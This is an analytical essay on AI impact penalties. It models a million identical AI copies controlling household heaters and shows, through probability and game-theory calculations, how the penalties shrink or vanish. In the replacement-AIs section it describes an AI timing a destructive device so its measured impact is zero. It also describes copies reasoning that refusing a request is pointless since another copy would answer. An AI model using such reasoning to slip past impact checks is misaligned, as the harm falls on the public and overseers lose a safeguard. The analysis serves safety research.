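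A measure can also count everyone's losses correctly but then divide them by so large a number that they barely register. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) judges an AI by the expected value of what happens after its deployment, and compares that with two other values. The baseline value is what people would get with no AI deployed. The orthogonal value, usually far lower, is what they would get from a simple course of events unrelated to human preferences. An AI's performance is more catastrophic the further it falls from the baseline value towards the orthogonal value. If the gap between them is $100,000 for each of the 2 million people, or $200 billion in all, a heating copy's expected loss of $200 is a billionth of it. This suits Marklund and colleagues, who want to distinguish a catastrophe from a broken vase and aren't proposing an impact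 penalty. As a penalty on one copy, the fraction would be far too small to matter.

### Expected change and expected size

Unlike switching on a heater, some acts might either cause a blackout or prevent one. For these acts, it matters whether a penalty averages the effects before or after ignoring their direction.

Suppose a household has an old push-button that turns the heater on if it is off and off if it is on. A copy can press the button but can't see the heater, and each position is equally likely. If exactly 499,999 others switch on, which has a chance of one in a million, pressing the button decides the outcome. Half of the time it causes a blackout and half of the time it prevents one. The three natural ways of scoring the two acts give different charges:

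| | Switching a heater on | Pressing the button |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the expected change | $200 | $0 |
| Expected size of the change | $200 | $200 |
| Expected harm, ignoring benefits | $200 | $100 |

Both of Armstrong and Levinstein's main measures belong in the first row. They compare two probabilities or two averages before taking the absolute value, so the button's two possible effects cancel. Turner and colleagues' formula works the same way because each Qᵢ is already an average. Relative reachability belongs in the last row if the designers compare individual states before averaging, because a state in which the copy prevented the blackout then can't offset a state in which the copy caused it.

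Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, argue for the last row. They define the expected harm of an action as

E[max(0, U₀ − U)]

where U is how well off a person is after the action and U₀ is how well off the same person would have been after some default action. They then subtract this harm, multiplied by a weight, from the utility that the AI maximises.

Richens and colleagues' main example is a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, so 80% survive. Another cures 80% and kills 20%, so 80% also survive. The expected change is the same for both, but with the second treatment, 10% of patients die who would have lived without it, and Richens and colleagues note that doctors prefer the first. They prove that the expected change always equals expected benefit minus expected harm. For the button,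 that is $100 − $100, or zero.

Their definition concerns one user, and for a heating copy the natural user is its household. For a household of two, the expected harm of the blackout is $200 times one in a million, or a fiftieth of a cent. For the expected harm to reach $200, designers would have to include the whole public in U. The version in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) needs the same change, because its outcome is either 0 or 1 and a pivotal blackout counts as 1 whatever its size. The paper also derives limits on what an outsider can infer from an AI's behaviour about the harm the AI expects to do. If the grid holds about half the time whether or not the copy switches on, those limits are zero and one half.

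Comparing outcomes one at a time works only if the copy's act and its effects are the only differences between the two worlds. Suppose a designer simulates the baseline separately, with a fresh draw for the other copies. Even if this copy does nothing, there is a 25% chance that the grid fails in the real world and holds in the simulated one. The copy's expected charge is then $50,000,000 for holding back and $50,000,100 for switching on. Richens and colleagues avoid this problem with a causal model that keeps everything outside the AI's influence the same in both worlds.

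A penalty that counts the expected size of every change, and never lets changes cancel, would be huge for anything an AI did, because almost any act changes the distant future enormously in some direction. Naiff and Goel observe that lifting a finger may eventually alter the weather, delay a conception by seconds and lead to the birth of a different person. They therefore recommend counting only the impact that the AI can predict.

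### Apricots, biscuits and a close election

Unpredictability also excuses the apricot breakfast in Armstrong and Levinstein's election example. Penalizing the AI by pH for the voter's chance of deciding the election might seem to conflict with that excuse.

Suppose the voter has a one-in-a-million chance of being decisive and $200 million depends on the result. Suppose also that serving apricots instead of biscuits has a 10% chance of changing the vote, with Alice and Bob equally likely to gain. The expected size of the effect is 10% of $200 (a millionth of $200 million), or $20. But the expected change is zero, and so is any penalty in the first row of the table. For the heating copy, those penalties are still the full $200.

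A copy whose minor effect swings an election can be excused only because the effect's direction was unpredictable, not because many other minor effects could have swung the election too. Many other acts are also pivotal when a grid fails at exactly 500,000 heaters, and if their presence were an excuse, no copy would ever be penalized.

The excuse therefore depends on what the AI knows. If it learned that apricots make this voter 10 percentage points more likely to choose Alice, the expected change would be $20, and the breakfast would incur a penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein welcome this dependence because they say an AI's limited foresight helps separate its small accidental effects from large deliberate ones.

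Leaving breakfast unpenalized is less welcome when many copies make it. Suppose a million copies serve apricots to a million voters. If each voter reacts independently, about 50,000 switch to Alice and 50,000 to Bob, and the net effect is typically a few hundred votes. But apricots might push everyone the same way, giving one candidate 100,000 more votes, without any copy knowing which candidate that is. If every division of the vote was equally likely beforehand, the menu would change the winner in about one election in ten, an expected effect of $20 million in one direction or the other. Each copy's expected change is still zero, so measures that assign no penalty to a single breakfast also assign none to all million. A penalty equal to the expected size of the change would be $20 per copy, which adds up to the same $20 million.

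## What do the copies do when each is charged its expected impact?

Suppose a penalty charges each heating copy pH, counting everybody's losses and with μ set to 1. A copy then switches on only if its household saves more than the charge. The charge shrinks towards zero as the number of copies grows, but this need not be a fatal weakness. A more serious difficulty is that p depends on what the other copies do, and they are subject to the same penalty.

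### Why a shrinking charge can still be large enough

Let g be the saving from switching on, $1 in the heating example. A copy holds back if g is less than pH. Since p is about f/n, this means g < fH/n, and multiplying both sides by n gives

ng < fH.

The left side is what the whole group would gain if every copy switched on. The right side is the rate at which expected harm rises as a larger share of the group switches on. Suppose f is 1 and an extra 1% of a million copies switch on. Those 10,000 heaters save $10,000 in total and raise the chance of a blackout by one percentage point, which adds $2 million of expected harm. The totals are the same for an extra 1% of 100 million copies that save one cent each, so each copy holds back in both cases.

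If each copy saves a full dollar and puts nobody new at risk, the condition fails above 200 million copies, because together they save more than the blackout costs. Letting the blackout happen is then correct if only total dollars matter, although the 2 million people who lose $100 each do not get the savings. Designers who object to this can raise μ so that a dollar of harm counts for more than a dollar saved.

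### Allowances that multiply

Almost everything a useful AI does has some impact, so designers may want to let each copy do a little harm without penalty. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 research agenda, mentions giving an agent a limited "budget" of impact.

Suppose each copy's first $5 of expected impact is free. In the table, the copies together always save $1 million if they all switch on, and f is always 1.

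| Copies | Saving per copy | pH | Charge after the allowance | Does the copy hold back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $1 | $200 | $195 | yes |
| 10 million | 10 cents | $20 | $15 | yes |
| 100 million | 1 cent | $2 | nothing | no |

Without the allowance, each copy in the last row would give up its one-cent gain to avoid a $2 charge. The allowance removes the charge, so all 100 million copies switch on, gaining $1 million in total and causing a $200 million blackout.

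A copy with an allowance of a holds back only if n(g + a) < fH. Like the saving, the allowance is multiplied by n, but it doesn't shrink when an operator splits the same work among more copies. In this example, the penalty stops working at just under 40 million copies. Designers could avoid this by fixing an allowance for the whole group and dividing it by n, but they would have to cut every copy's share whenever the operator started more copies.

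*Towards a New Impact Measure*, an early post on attainable utility preservation, describes a stricter kind of budget. The agent has a device that makes one paperclip, and the impact of making that paperclip is the unit. The budget is a chosen number of these units, and the agent's objective subtracts the impact of its whole plan divided by the budget. Because the task is worth at most 1, a plan that exceeds the budget always scores worse than doing nothing. Impact within the budget also lowers the score. But each copy would have its own budget, so a hundred million copies could together have a hundred million times the impact that one budget allows.

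Naiff and Goel consider it an open problem to turn even a correct penalty into a satisfactory constraint, because an agent may foresee long-term effects that its designers don't. The designers may therefore misjudge how much impact is safe. The number of copies can also lead them to misjudge it, since a limit that is safe for one copy, or for a million, may be useless for a hundred million.

### When every copy responds to the penalty

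So far f has come from a forecast that the penalty doesn't affect. But if the penalty persuades copies to hold back, fewer will switch on, and a good forecast has to allow for that. Game theorists look for an equilibrium, a pattern of choices in which nobody can do better by changing their own choice alone. With a million copies and a threshold of 500,000, the simplest patterns work out as follows:

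- If all million switch on, no copy is pivotal, so the charge is zero. A copy that held back would lose its dollar and the grid would fail anyway. This is an equilibrium, with a blackout every evening.
- If nobody switches on, a single heater can't bring the grid down. Its charge is also zero, so a copy would gain $1 by switching on, and this is not an equilibrium.
- If exactly 499,999 switch on, each of them keeps its dollar free of charge. Any other copy that joined them would cause the blackout and pay $200 million. This is an equilibrium and the grid holds, but something has to determine which copies go without.

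The copies may also randomise. Suppose each switches on with probability q, independently of the others, and every copy knows q. A copy will leave its choice to chance only if both options are worth the same to it. The charge must then be exactly $1, which makes p one in 200 million, or 5 in a billion. At q = 0.5, p is 0.0008, about 160,000 times too high. The bell curve therefore has to fall to about 6 millionths of its peak height:

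e^(−z²/2) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁻⁶, which gives z ≈ 4.9.

One standard deviation is 0.05 percentage points of the group, so q must be about 0.245 percentage points above or below one half. The two solutions are 0.4976 and 0.5024.

When q is 0.4976, about 497,600 copies switch on in an average evening. The grid fails only if the total is at least 4.9 standard deviations above that, which has a chance of about 1 in 2 million. The expected harm is about $100 an evening, and the savings are nearly $500,000. A designer who had to give every copy the same probability would also choose this q to maximize total savings minus expected harm.

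The mixture at 0.4976 is stable. If slightly more copies switch on, the total moves closer to the threshold, p rises, and the charge goes above $1, so some copies switch off again. If slightly fewer switch on, the charge drops below $1 and others take their place. The mixture at 0.5024 is unstable. A few more heaters move the total further above the threshold, which lowers p and the charge, so more copies switch on until all of them have. The nearly perfect outcome at 0.4976 is therefore only about half a percentage point below the level above which the copies slide into permanent blackout.

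The copies can reach the stable mixture without tossing coins. If savings were spread evenly between $0 and $2, and each copy switched on whenever its household's saving exceeded the charge, a charge of just over $1 would produce the same 49.76%.

Changing μ barely changes the mixture. If μ is 100, then 49.71% of the copies switch on and the chance of a blackout is 1 in 240 million. If μ is 0.01, then 49.81% switch on and the chance is 1 in 16,000. But the blackout equilibrium exists at every μ, because the penalty there is μ times zero. Tuning procedures for a single AI start from a μ so large that the AI does nothing. A large group has no such starting point, because "everyone does nothing" isn't an equilibrium at any μ.

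### The same equilibria in a game about public goods

The heating copies are playing a game from Palfrey and Rosenthal's *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods* (1984). Each of n people may contribute a fixed amount towards something that benefits everyone, and they get it only if at least k people contribute. Here, a copy contributes by leaving its heater off, and the grid keeps working only if at least 500,001 copies do so. The ratio of each contribution to the benefit is g/H, or 5 in a billion. Palfrey and Rosenthal found an equilibrium in which exactly k people contribute, which matches the case with 499,999 heaters on.

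The remaining cases match results in Nöldeke and Peña's *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game* (2020), which considers equilibria in which everyone has the same probability of paying. Nobody paying is always a stable equilibrium. Everybody paying is an equilibrium only if everybody's payment is needed. If the cost is below the highest value that p can reach, there are also two mixed equilibria, and the one with the higher probability of paying is stable. Nöldeke and Peña concentrate on that one because it is the best the group can achieve without assigning roles. They don't show that a group will reach it instead of the equilibrium in which nobody pays.

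They also prove a version of the economist Mancur Olson's 1965 claim that larger groups are less likely to get what they collectively want. If the number of payers required stays fixed while the group grows, the chance of success in the best of these equilibria falls. The effect would be slight for the heating copies. If the grid's capacity grew by one heater for every new copy, so that 500,001 copies holding back were always enough to prevent a blackout, the chance of a blackout would rise from 1 in 2 million to at most about 1 in 1.4 million.

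If the threshold is instead a fixed share of the group, the highest possible p shrinks like 1/√n, and Palfrey and Rosenthal expected mixtures to disappear in large populations. The population size at which they disappear depends on whose losses each copy counts. If each copy counted only the $200 that its own household of two would lose, the mixtures would disappear above about 25,000 copies. If each copy counts the full $200 million, they disappear only above about 25 quadrillion. Counting everyone's losses therefore increases the charge and also gives a million copies that all follow the same rule an equilibrium other than the blackout.

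Even where a good equilibrium exists, real groups may fail to reach it. *Voting on Thresholds for Public Goods* (Rauchdobler, Sausgruber and Tyran, 2010) reports a one-shot experiment in which a project went ahead only if contributions reached a minimum size. In theory, the minimum gives people a chance to coordinate on a better outcome, but coordination often failed, and minimums that the experimenters imposed were ineffective at best and often made things worse. The subjects were people, and AI copies might coordinate better, but a copy can't tell from the penalty alone which equilibrium to expect.

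### Uncertainty widens the margin

The mixture at 49.76% assumes that every copy can predict the group's share to within a fraction of a point. On real evenings the share varies more than that, because households' plans change together. Suppose the actual share equals the intended share plus a swing that follows a bell curve. The charge equals $1 when f is 0.005, which happens at the following shares.

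| Standard deviation of the swing | Stable share | Tipping point | Chance of a blackout | Savings per evening | Expected harm per evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent choices only | 49.8% | 50.2% | 1 in 2 million | $498,000 | $100 |
| 1 point | 45.8% | 54.2% | 1 in 89,000 | $458,000 | $2,200 |
| 3 points | 38.1% | 61.9% | 1 in 28,000 | $381,000 | $7,100 |
| 5 points | 30.8% | 69.2% | 1 in 16,000 | $308,000 | $12,000 |

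The copies leave more room below the threshold when the evening is less predictable, though no designer told them to. With a 3-point swing, they keep about 119,000 heaters in reserve. The tipping point also moves further away, so the group can recover from a larger disturbance. Uncertainty about the threshold has the same effect, because p depends only on the gap between the total and the threshold.

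None of these swings removes the blackout equilibrium. If all copies intend to switch on and a swing is typically 5 points, the threshold is 10 standard deviations away and the charge is practically zero. A small chance of much larger swings would remove it. If each copy gave a 1% probability to evenings on which any share from 0 to 100% was equally likely, f could never fall below 0.01 and the charge could never fall below $2, so every copy would hold back whatever it expected on a normal evening. The group would lose the $381,000 it could have saved fairly safely. The 1% would also need some basis in fact, since a copy with good evidence that the others always switch on could not honestly believe it.

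### Why turnout corrects itself

Voters face a similar circularity, because each person's chance of being decisive depends on how many others vote. Edlin and colleagues write the equilibrium as

t = Pr(c/b < K × N/(E × t))

where t is turnout, E is the number of eligible voters, c is a person's cost of voting, and b is the benefit per citizen as that person weighs it. The equation says that the share of people who find voting worthwhile at turnout t must itself be t. Suppose K is 10, a third of the population is eligible and b is $1. At 60% turnout, a person will vote if it costs less than $50. If turnout falls to 30%, the limit rises to $100 and more people vote.

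Lower turnout raises p because the two sides usually shrink together, so the race stays about as close in percentage terms but fewer ballots decide it. Heaters have no opposing side, so when more of them switch on, the total moves towards the threshold if it was below and away from it if it was above. Below the threshold, the group therefore corrects itself as an electorate does, but above it, each additional heater reduces the charge for the next one.

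Voting and switching on heaters differ most clearly when everybody acts. Nöldeke and Peña (2015), in *The symmetric equilibria of symmetric voter participation games with complete information*, study an election between two teams of equal size. If everyone votes, the result is a tie and every vote changes the outcome, so universal turnout is an equilibrium as long as voting costs less than half of what winning is worth. When a million heaters switch on together, by contrast, no single heater changes the outcome.

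Elections can have several equilibria too. In *A strategic calculus of voting* (1983), Palfrey and Rosenthal found that large electorates seem to have two main kinds. In one, hardly anyone votes. In the other, turnout is about twice the size of the smaller side, even when the cost of voting is nearly 37% of the value of winning. In 1985 they concluded that the second kind disappears once voters are unsure of one another's costs, and that turnout in a large election should then be close to zero. Evren describes this as the classical result that later theories had to overcome.

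Myatt blames the fragility on models in which everyone knows exactly how popular each candidate is. With aggregate uncertainty, his model has a single equilibrium, in which expected turnout is roughly

(benefit of winning ÷ cost of voting) ÷ (population × width of the poll's 95% confidence interval).

Wider uncertainty reduces turnout in this formula, just as it reduces the number of heaters in the stable mixture. But it leaves voters with only one equilibrium, whereas the heating copies still have two stable ones, the worse of which has a blackout every night.

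### Replacement AIs

Copies can also reach a harmful equilibrium when they run one after another. In a footnote, Armstrong and Levinstein admit that if the AI's start signal failed, people would probably try to turn it on again. They suggest that other methods could stop the AI from taking these later attempts into account, but don't give details.

One critic of the scheme has asked what the designers would do if the first AI never started. If they would start an identical one, the world would look much the same either way, so anything the first AI does has almost no measured impact. Starting a different AI with the same kind of penalty doesn't help if all such AIs would destroy the world when switched on. Each would correctly calculate that its absence changes nothing, because its successor would cause the same destruction. If the designers would use some other safety method instead and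 it would work, they never needed the penalty. If that method would fail, the baseline is itself a disaster, and the penalty rewards the AI for matching it.

Delaying the second attempt might not separate the two worlds, because the AI could plan around the delay. If the replacement would start three months later, the first AI could build a device that does its damage after four months, expecting the replacement to build the same one. Neither AI would then change what the world looks like after the fourth month.

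This is the same equilibrium as in the blackout example, with successors in place of neighbours. The impact penalty would not count against the AIs if they all caused destruction, though this doesn't show that they would want to. Using expected impact helps as long as the replacement is in doubt, but the penalty approaches zero as replacement becomes certain. For example, if there is a 1% chance that the designers would give up after a failed start, an AI that does $200 million of harm has an expected impact of $2 million.

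Armstrong and Levinstein's patch, which makes each AI indifferent to the others, has opposite effects in the two cases. If an AI considers only worlds in which no replacement ever starts, its measured impact is the full harm, which is what the designers want. But if each of the million heating copies considers only worlds in which all other heaters are off, each would conclude that its own heater is harmless.

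### Learning from events that almost never happen

A copy can hold back for the right reason only if it has a usable estimate of p. Developers train many AI systems by trial and error, strengthening whatever behaviour earned a high score. Suppose they score each simulated evening by the $1 saving minus the actual difference the copy made, and that every share of the other copies switching on is equally likely. The average score for switching on is then minus $199, but the score is plus $1 in 999,999 evenings out of a million.

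After 10,000 evenings, there is a 99% chance that the copy has never been pivotal. Its average score for switching on is then exactly $1, and it learns to switch on every time. In the remaining 1% of cases, it has usually been pivotal once, so its average score is about minus $20,000, which overstates the harm a hundredfold. Estimating the average harm to within about 10% would take around 100 million evenings.

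Pooling the records of many copies adds little information, because all the copies that switched on are pivotal on the same evening. A million copies running for a year produce only 365 independent observations. If one evening in a million is pivotal, the group would wait about 2,700 years for an example. Developers can stage such evenings often in a simulator, but they must weight each one by its real probability, which they can't learn from staging it.

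The remedy is to score each evening by a calculated pH instead of the difference the copy actually made. The average stays the same, but the copy is now charged $200 every time it switches on. The developers can estimate p from a forecast of the total, as Gelman and colleagues did for tied elections that nobody had observed. If shares are spread evenly, the total will come within two points of the threshold on about 15 evenings a year, which is enough to estimate the charge to within roughly 25%.

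Forecasts based on past evenings bring the circularity back, though. Suppose the records come from before the penalty, when 51% of copies switched on, give or take 3 points. The charge is then $2,500, so no copy switches on during the first evening with the penalty. If the copies base their next forecast on that evening, they expect nobody to switch on, calculate a charge of zero and all switch on, and the grid fails. They then forecast that everybody will switch on, which again makes the charge zero, so the blackout repeats every evening.

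Slower learning avoids this. If only 1% of the copies reconsidered their choice each evening, with the same 3-point swing, the share would drift down from 51% and settle near 38% in about a month. Since the penalty and the copies are the same in both cases, whether they reach the safe equilibrium or the blackout depends on how quickly they update their forecasts. That speed is not part of any definition of impact.

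### Ignoring very small probabilities

In the stable mixtures p is 5 in a billion, and many people would treat a chance that small as zero. Guillermo Owen and Bernard Grofman dismissed a much larger chance in 1984, when they advised that a voter with a one-in-21,000 chance of affecting an election is "best off staying home". Myatt quotes them and replies that whether such a chance is too small depends on what the result is worth.

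If heating copies ignored small probabilities, the penalty would lose most of its benefit. Suppose the evening's swing is 3 points and each copy treats any p below one in a million as zero. Copies then switch on until p reaches one in a million, which happens at a share of 43.2% instead of 38.1%. Each evening, the group saves about $51,000 more, but expected harm rises from $7,100 to about $2.3 million. Blackouts increase from one in 77 years to about four a year.

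A higher cut-off removes the penalty completely. With a 3-point swing, p never exceeds about 1 in 75,000, even when the forecast is centred on the threshold. Copies that ignored every chance of one in 21,000 or less would therefore never hold back and would cause a blackout every evening. A cut-off on p works like a free allowance, but it also has the defect that the free amount grows with the stakes. With a cut-off of one in a million, a copy can ignore $200 of expected harm when $200 million is at stake, and $200,000 when $200 billion is at stake.

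There is still reason to be wary of very small probabilities. Estimates of them are unreliable, and a far-fetched scenario can dominate every decision if its stakes are large enough. If a copy thought there was a one in a trillion chance that its heater would set off a catastrophe costing $1 quadrillion, the charge would be $1,000 and the copy would leave the heater off. Nobody could collect evidence about that probability, whereas records of the evening load are direct evidence about the chance of a blackout.

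If all million copies switched on, the blackout would be certain, but the chance of the imagined catastrophe would still be only about one in a million. A cut-off on the chance that the whole group causes the harm could therefore ignore the catastrophe and still count the blackout. No cut-off on each copy's own p can do this, since the blackout's p may be tiny only because a million copies share the risk.

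## What happens to the pivot probability when copies decide alike?

All the heating copies share one set of weights and see the same electricity price. Suppose they always make the same choice, so that on some evenings all million switch on and on the others none do. The number of other copies switching on is then either 999,999 or zero, never 499,999. The pivot probability p is therefore zero, and so is the charge pH, however large H is.

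In earlier examples, a copy's expected impact disappeared when it could forecast the turnout precisely, and returned when it was uncertain. When copies decide alike, p is zero even if a copy has no idea whether a blackout is coming. It can put the chance at 1%, 50% or 99%. If this copy alone chose differently, 999,999 heaters would be on instead of a million, or one instead of none, and neither change would cause or prevent a blackout.

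The same is true of every threshold from 2 to 999,999. Uncertainty about the threshold restores the charge only if the threshold might be one or one million. If engineers know that the grid fails somewhere between 450,000 and 550,000 heaters, p is still zero. If every threshold from one to a million were equally likely, the charge would return to $200, but only because the copy would then assign a one-in-a-million chance to the grid surviving 999,999 heaters and failing at the next. The charge also omits harm that grows gradually between 450,000 and 550,000 heaters, because the total never falls within that range.

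### Copies that usually agree

Real copies may agree often without agreeing always. Correlation measures how closely two copies' choices go together: it is 0 if they choose independently and 1 if they always choose alike. To vary it, suppose each evening has its own probability q of switching on, which every copy follows independently of the others, and that the forecast for q is a Beta(a, a) distribution. This is a standard family of forecasts for a share, with a density proportional to

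qᵃ⁻¹ × (1 − q)ᵃ⁻¹.

If a is 1, every share is equally likely, as in the earlier examples. If a is above 1, the forecast has a single peak at 50%. If a is below 1, the forecast is lowest at 50% and rises towards 0% and 100%.

The correlation between two copies is the variance of q divided by the variance of a single copy's choice. The variance of q is 1/(4(2a + 1)) and that of a choice is 1/4, so the correlation is 1/(2a + 1). The density at the threshold is

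f = 4¹⁻ᵃ/B(a, a)

where B(a, a) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing f by a million gives p.

| a | Correlation between two copies | How often two copies choose alike | p | Charge pH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent copies, q = 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 1 in 1,250 | $160,000 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 50.2% | 1 in 89,000 | $2,250 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 52% | 1 in 280,000 | $700 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 67% | 1 in 1 million | $200 |
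| 0.1 | 0.83 | 92% | 1 in 5.7 million | $35 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 99% | 1 in 51 million | $4 |
| 0.001 | 0.998 | 99.9% | 1 in 500 million | 40 cents |
| Always alike | 1 | 100% | 0 | $0 |

In every row, the chance of a blackout is about one half, because the forecast is symmetrical around the threshold, and the expected harm is therefore about $100 million an evening. The charges on all the copies add up to $160 billion in the top row, $400,000 when a is 0.001, and nothing in the bottom row.

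When a is small, B(a, a) is about 2/a, so f is about 2a. For highly correlated copies, the charge is therefore about $200 multiplied by one minus the correlation. It falls below the $1 that a copy saves once the correlation passes 0.995, meaning two copies choose differently on fewer than one evening in 400.

At that point, the copies' response to the forecast makes it wrong. If a is 0.001, each of the million copies compares a charge of 40 cents with a saving of $1 and switches on, so the blackout becomes certain instead of having the forecast one-in-two chance. The penalty can itself make the copies behave more alike, since it gives them all the same number to act on.

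Designers could raise μ, the weight on the penalty, to make up for the smaller charge. At a correlation of 0.998, μ would have to be above 2.5, and at 0.9999, above 50. At a correlation of exactly 1, no μ is large enough. Designers would also need to know the correlation precisely, and the record of past evenings would hardly help, because when a is 0.001, the total comes within two percentage points of the threshold only about once in 34 years.

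### Two peaks at opposite ends

Ord's lower bound on p assumes a forecast with a single peak, but any Beta forecast with a below 1 has two. If the chance of a blackout is 50%, the bound would guarantee a charge of at least $200, but the actual charge is $4 when a is 0.01. The two peaks in Liron and Enoch's imagined election were four points apart, close enough for ordinary forecasting errors to fill the gap. Here the peaks are at 0% and 100%, and when a is 0.01, the share is below 1% or above 99% on more than 95% of evenings.

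Ord's suggested method for a landslide with an unknown winner still works here, but it guarantees little. When a is 0.01, the forecast is an even mixture of two forecasts, one peaking at nobody and one at everybody. Each of these gives its less likely outcome a chance of about 0.7%, so the bound guarantees a charge of about $2.70. When a is 0.001, it guarantees only 28 cents.

Agreement among only some of the copies can reduce the charge to zero. Suppose some of the million copies form a bloc that always acts alike, while every possible split among the remaining copies is equally likely, whatever the bloc does. With a bloc of 400,000, each copy's charge is about $333. With 499,000 it is about $399, because fewer copies outside the bloc leave fewer possible totals, each of them more likely. With 501,000 it is zero, because the bloc alone determines whether the grid fails and no single copy,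 inside or outside it, can change the outcome. As a program gains customers, its charge per copy could therefore rise to about $399 and then fall to zero after 2,000 more households sign up.

Voters can raise their chance of being decisive by forming a bloc, an advantage that copies lack. In *How much does a vote count?*, Gelman and Katz (2001) consider an election with nine voters who choose by tossing coins. Without blocs, each voter has a 27.3% chance of being decisive. If five of them agree to hold their own vote first and then all support its winner, each of the five has a 37.5% chance, but the other four are never decisive. The average across all nine falls to 20.8%. Gelman and Katz prove that when voters choose by tossing coins, no arrangement of blocs can raise the average above that of a simple majority vote.

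The five keep their power because a member who tips the preliminary vote moves all five ballots. A heating copy has no such vote within its bloc. The bloc controls the outcome, but a copy that decides differently from the rest changes only its own heater.

### Influence and effect

Mossel (2020), in *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation*, defines two measures of a voter's importance. Influence is the probability that the voter is pivotal, which is p. Effect is the difference between the outcome's probability when the voter acts and its probability when the voter does not. For a heating copy that is

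effect = P(blackout | this copy is on) − P(blackout | this copy is off).

A copy's influence is the probability that its choice is pivotal, and its effect is how much more likely a blackout is when that copy is on than when it is off. The two are equal if the copies choose independently. With a million independent copies and a q of 0.5, both are about 0.0008. As the copies' choices become more alike, which a lower value of a represents, influence falls and effect rises. When a is 1, influence is one in a million, but the chance of a blackout is 75% if a given copy is on and 25% if it is off, so the effect is 0.5. When a is 0.01, influence is one in 51 million and the effect is 0.99. If all copies always choose alike, influence is 0 and the effect is 1.

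The effect contains information about the group's safety that influence does not. In an example adapted from Mossel's, each voter has a 55% chance of voting for Alice. If they choose independently, she is almost certain to win a large election, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785. Suppose instead that a single number, equally likely to be anywhere from 10% to 100%, sets every voter's chance of choosing her. Any one voter still has a 55% chance of supporting Alice, but she wins only when the number is above 50%, which happens 56% of the time, however many people vote.

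Mossel proves that small effects rule this out in a majority vote. Let r be each copy's probability of holding back, with r above one half, and let δ be the largest effect of any copy. The grid fails when at least half of the copies switch on, and his result gives

P(blackout) ≤ δ × r(1 − r)/(r − ½).

Suppose each copy holds back on 60% of evenings. If no copy's effect exceeds 0.01, the chance of a blackout is at most 2.4%. Small influences don't guarantee this limit, because if all the copies hold back on the same 60% of evenings, every copy's influence is zero but the grid still fails on the other 40%.

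However, a copy can have a large effect without causing anything. If a copy's house has its own generator, its heater draws nothing from the grid, so the copy is never pivotal. But if it always chooses as the others do, its effect is 1. Mossel's example is a voter whose ballot never matters and who always supports the favorite in the polls. Effects can also be negative, as for a voter who always backs the underdog. A copy that turned on its heater only on evenings when the others left theirs off would have an effect of −1, although its heater adds load like any other.

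Multiplying the effect by the stakes would therefore be a poor penalty for a single copy. In a group that always chooses alike, the copy with the generator would be charged $200 million, and the charges for the whole group would total $200 trillion. The effect shows that the copies' choices are correlated with the blackout, but responsibility for the harm has to lie with something other than the individual copy, such as the decision rule the copies share.

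Mossel suggests that effect may still matter to voters. He argues that individual effects in real elections tend to stay large however many people vote, and this may be why a voter can identify with a result that one ballot almost never decides.

### How alike are copies of one model?

In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values and behavior Anthropic intends for its model Claude, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask Claude to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message. Because so many people write to Claude, they say, its decisions about how to respond are "more like *policies* than individual choices". They also warn that errors can compound or recur across conversations, which makes them harder to correct than one person's mistake. Both remarks assume that copies in the same situation will do much the same thing, though neither quantifies this.

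The constitution also lists the counterfactual impact of Claude's actions among the factors to consider when weighing a possible harm, and gives freely available information as its example. That consideration could fail in the same way as the heating penalty. A copy might reason that refusing a request is pointless because the user can open a new conversation and ask another copy. If every copy reasoned like this, they would all answer, even though they could have kept the information from the user if they had all refused.

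Researchers have mostly measured agreement between different models, and mostly on test questions. The figures suggest that models often go wrong together:

- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on the questions that both got wrong. Two of Meta's Llama models, one built on the other, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so 99.87% of the time, with no publicly stated connection between them. More accurate models tended to be more alike in their errors.
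- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.
- *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found much less agreement on 46 difficult science questions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and several Claude models agreed on the most frequent answer to between 48% and 63% of them. All four models tested were wrong on six of the questions, but the sample is small and the evidence that they shared errors was not always statistically significant.

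In the Colombian test, a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Condorcet's reasoning suggests that a majority of many fairly accurate voters should do better than any one of them. The paper attributes the majority's lower score to shared errors, though weak models among the 15 may also have reduced it.

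None of these figures measures the correlation between two heating copies. Agreement on questions that both models got wrong leaves out the questions they got right, and when a question has one attractive wrong option, even unrelated models will often pick it. Two heating copies should agree more than different models do, because they have identical weights and choosing the cheapest minute of the evening is much easier than answering a difficult science question. But when agreement is close to 100%, very small differences in it have a large effect on the charge. If two copies chose alike on 97% of evenings, a Beta forecast would still give a charge of about $12, enough to make a copy hold back. The charge drops below $1 only when they choose alike on more than 99.75% of evenings.

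### What random sampling and different prompts add

Copies with the same weights can still act differently on the same input, because a language model usually picks each word or action at random according to the probabilities it assigns to the options. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, the models were fairly consistent even on questions they all tended to get wrong in the same way, with average consistency scores of about 0.85 for GPT-4.1 and 0.78 for Claude. On such questions, a noticeable minority of runs still give a different answer.

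Any measure of how alike copies are has to allow for this. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) runs each model several times on the same question and compares every run of one model with every run of the other. Among the comparisons in which at least one run is wrong, it calculates the share in which both give the same wrong answer. Researchers could use the same method to compare runs of a single model, which would be closer to what designers of the heating copies need.

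Random sampling adds little to p. Suppose the copies have a common choice each evening, on or off with equal probability, and each independently departs from it one time in 100. The number switching on is then within a few hundred of either 990,000 or 10,000, and in practice never comes near 500,000. The correlation between two copies is 0.96. A Beta forecast with that correlation would give a charge of $8, but here the charge is zero. To calculate the charge, designers therefore need to know both how often two copies agree and whether the disagreements are spread evenly over all evenings or concentrated on a few when the group is badly split.

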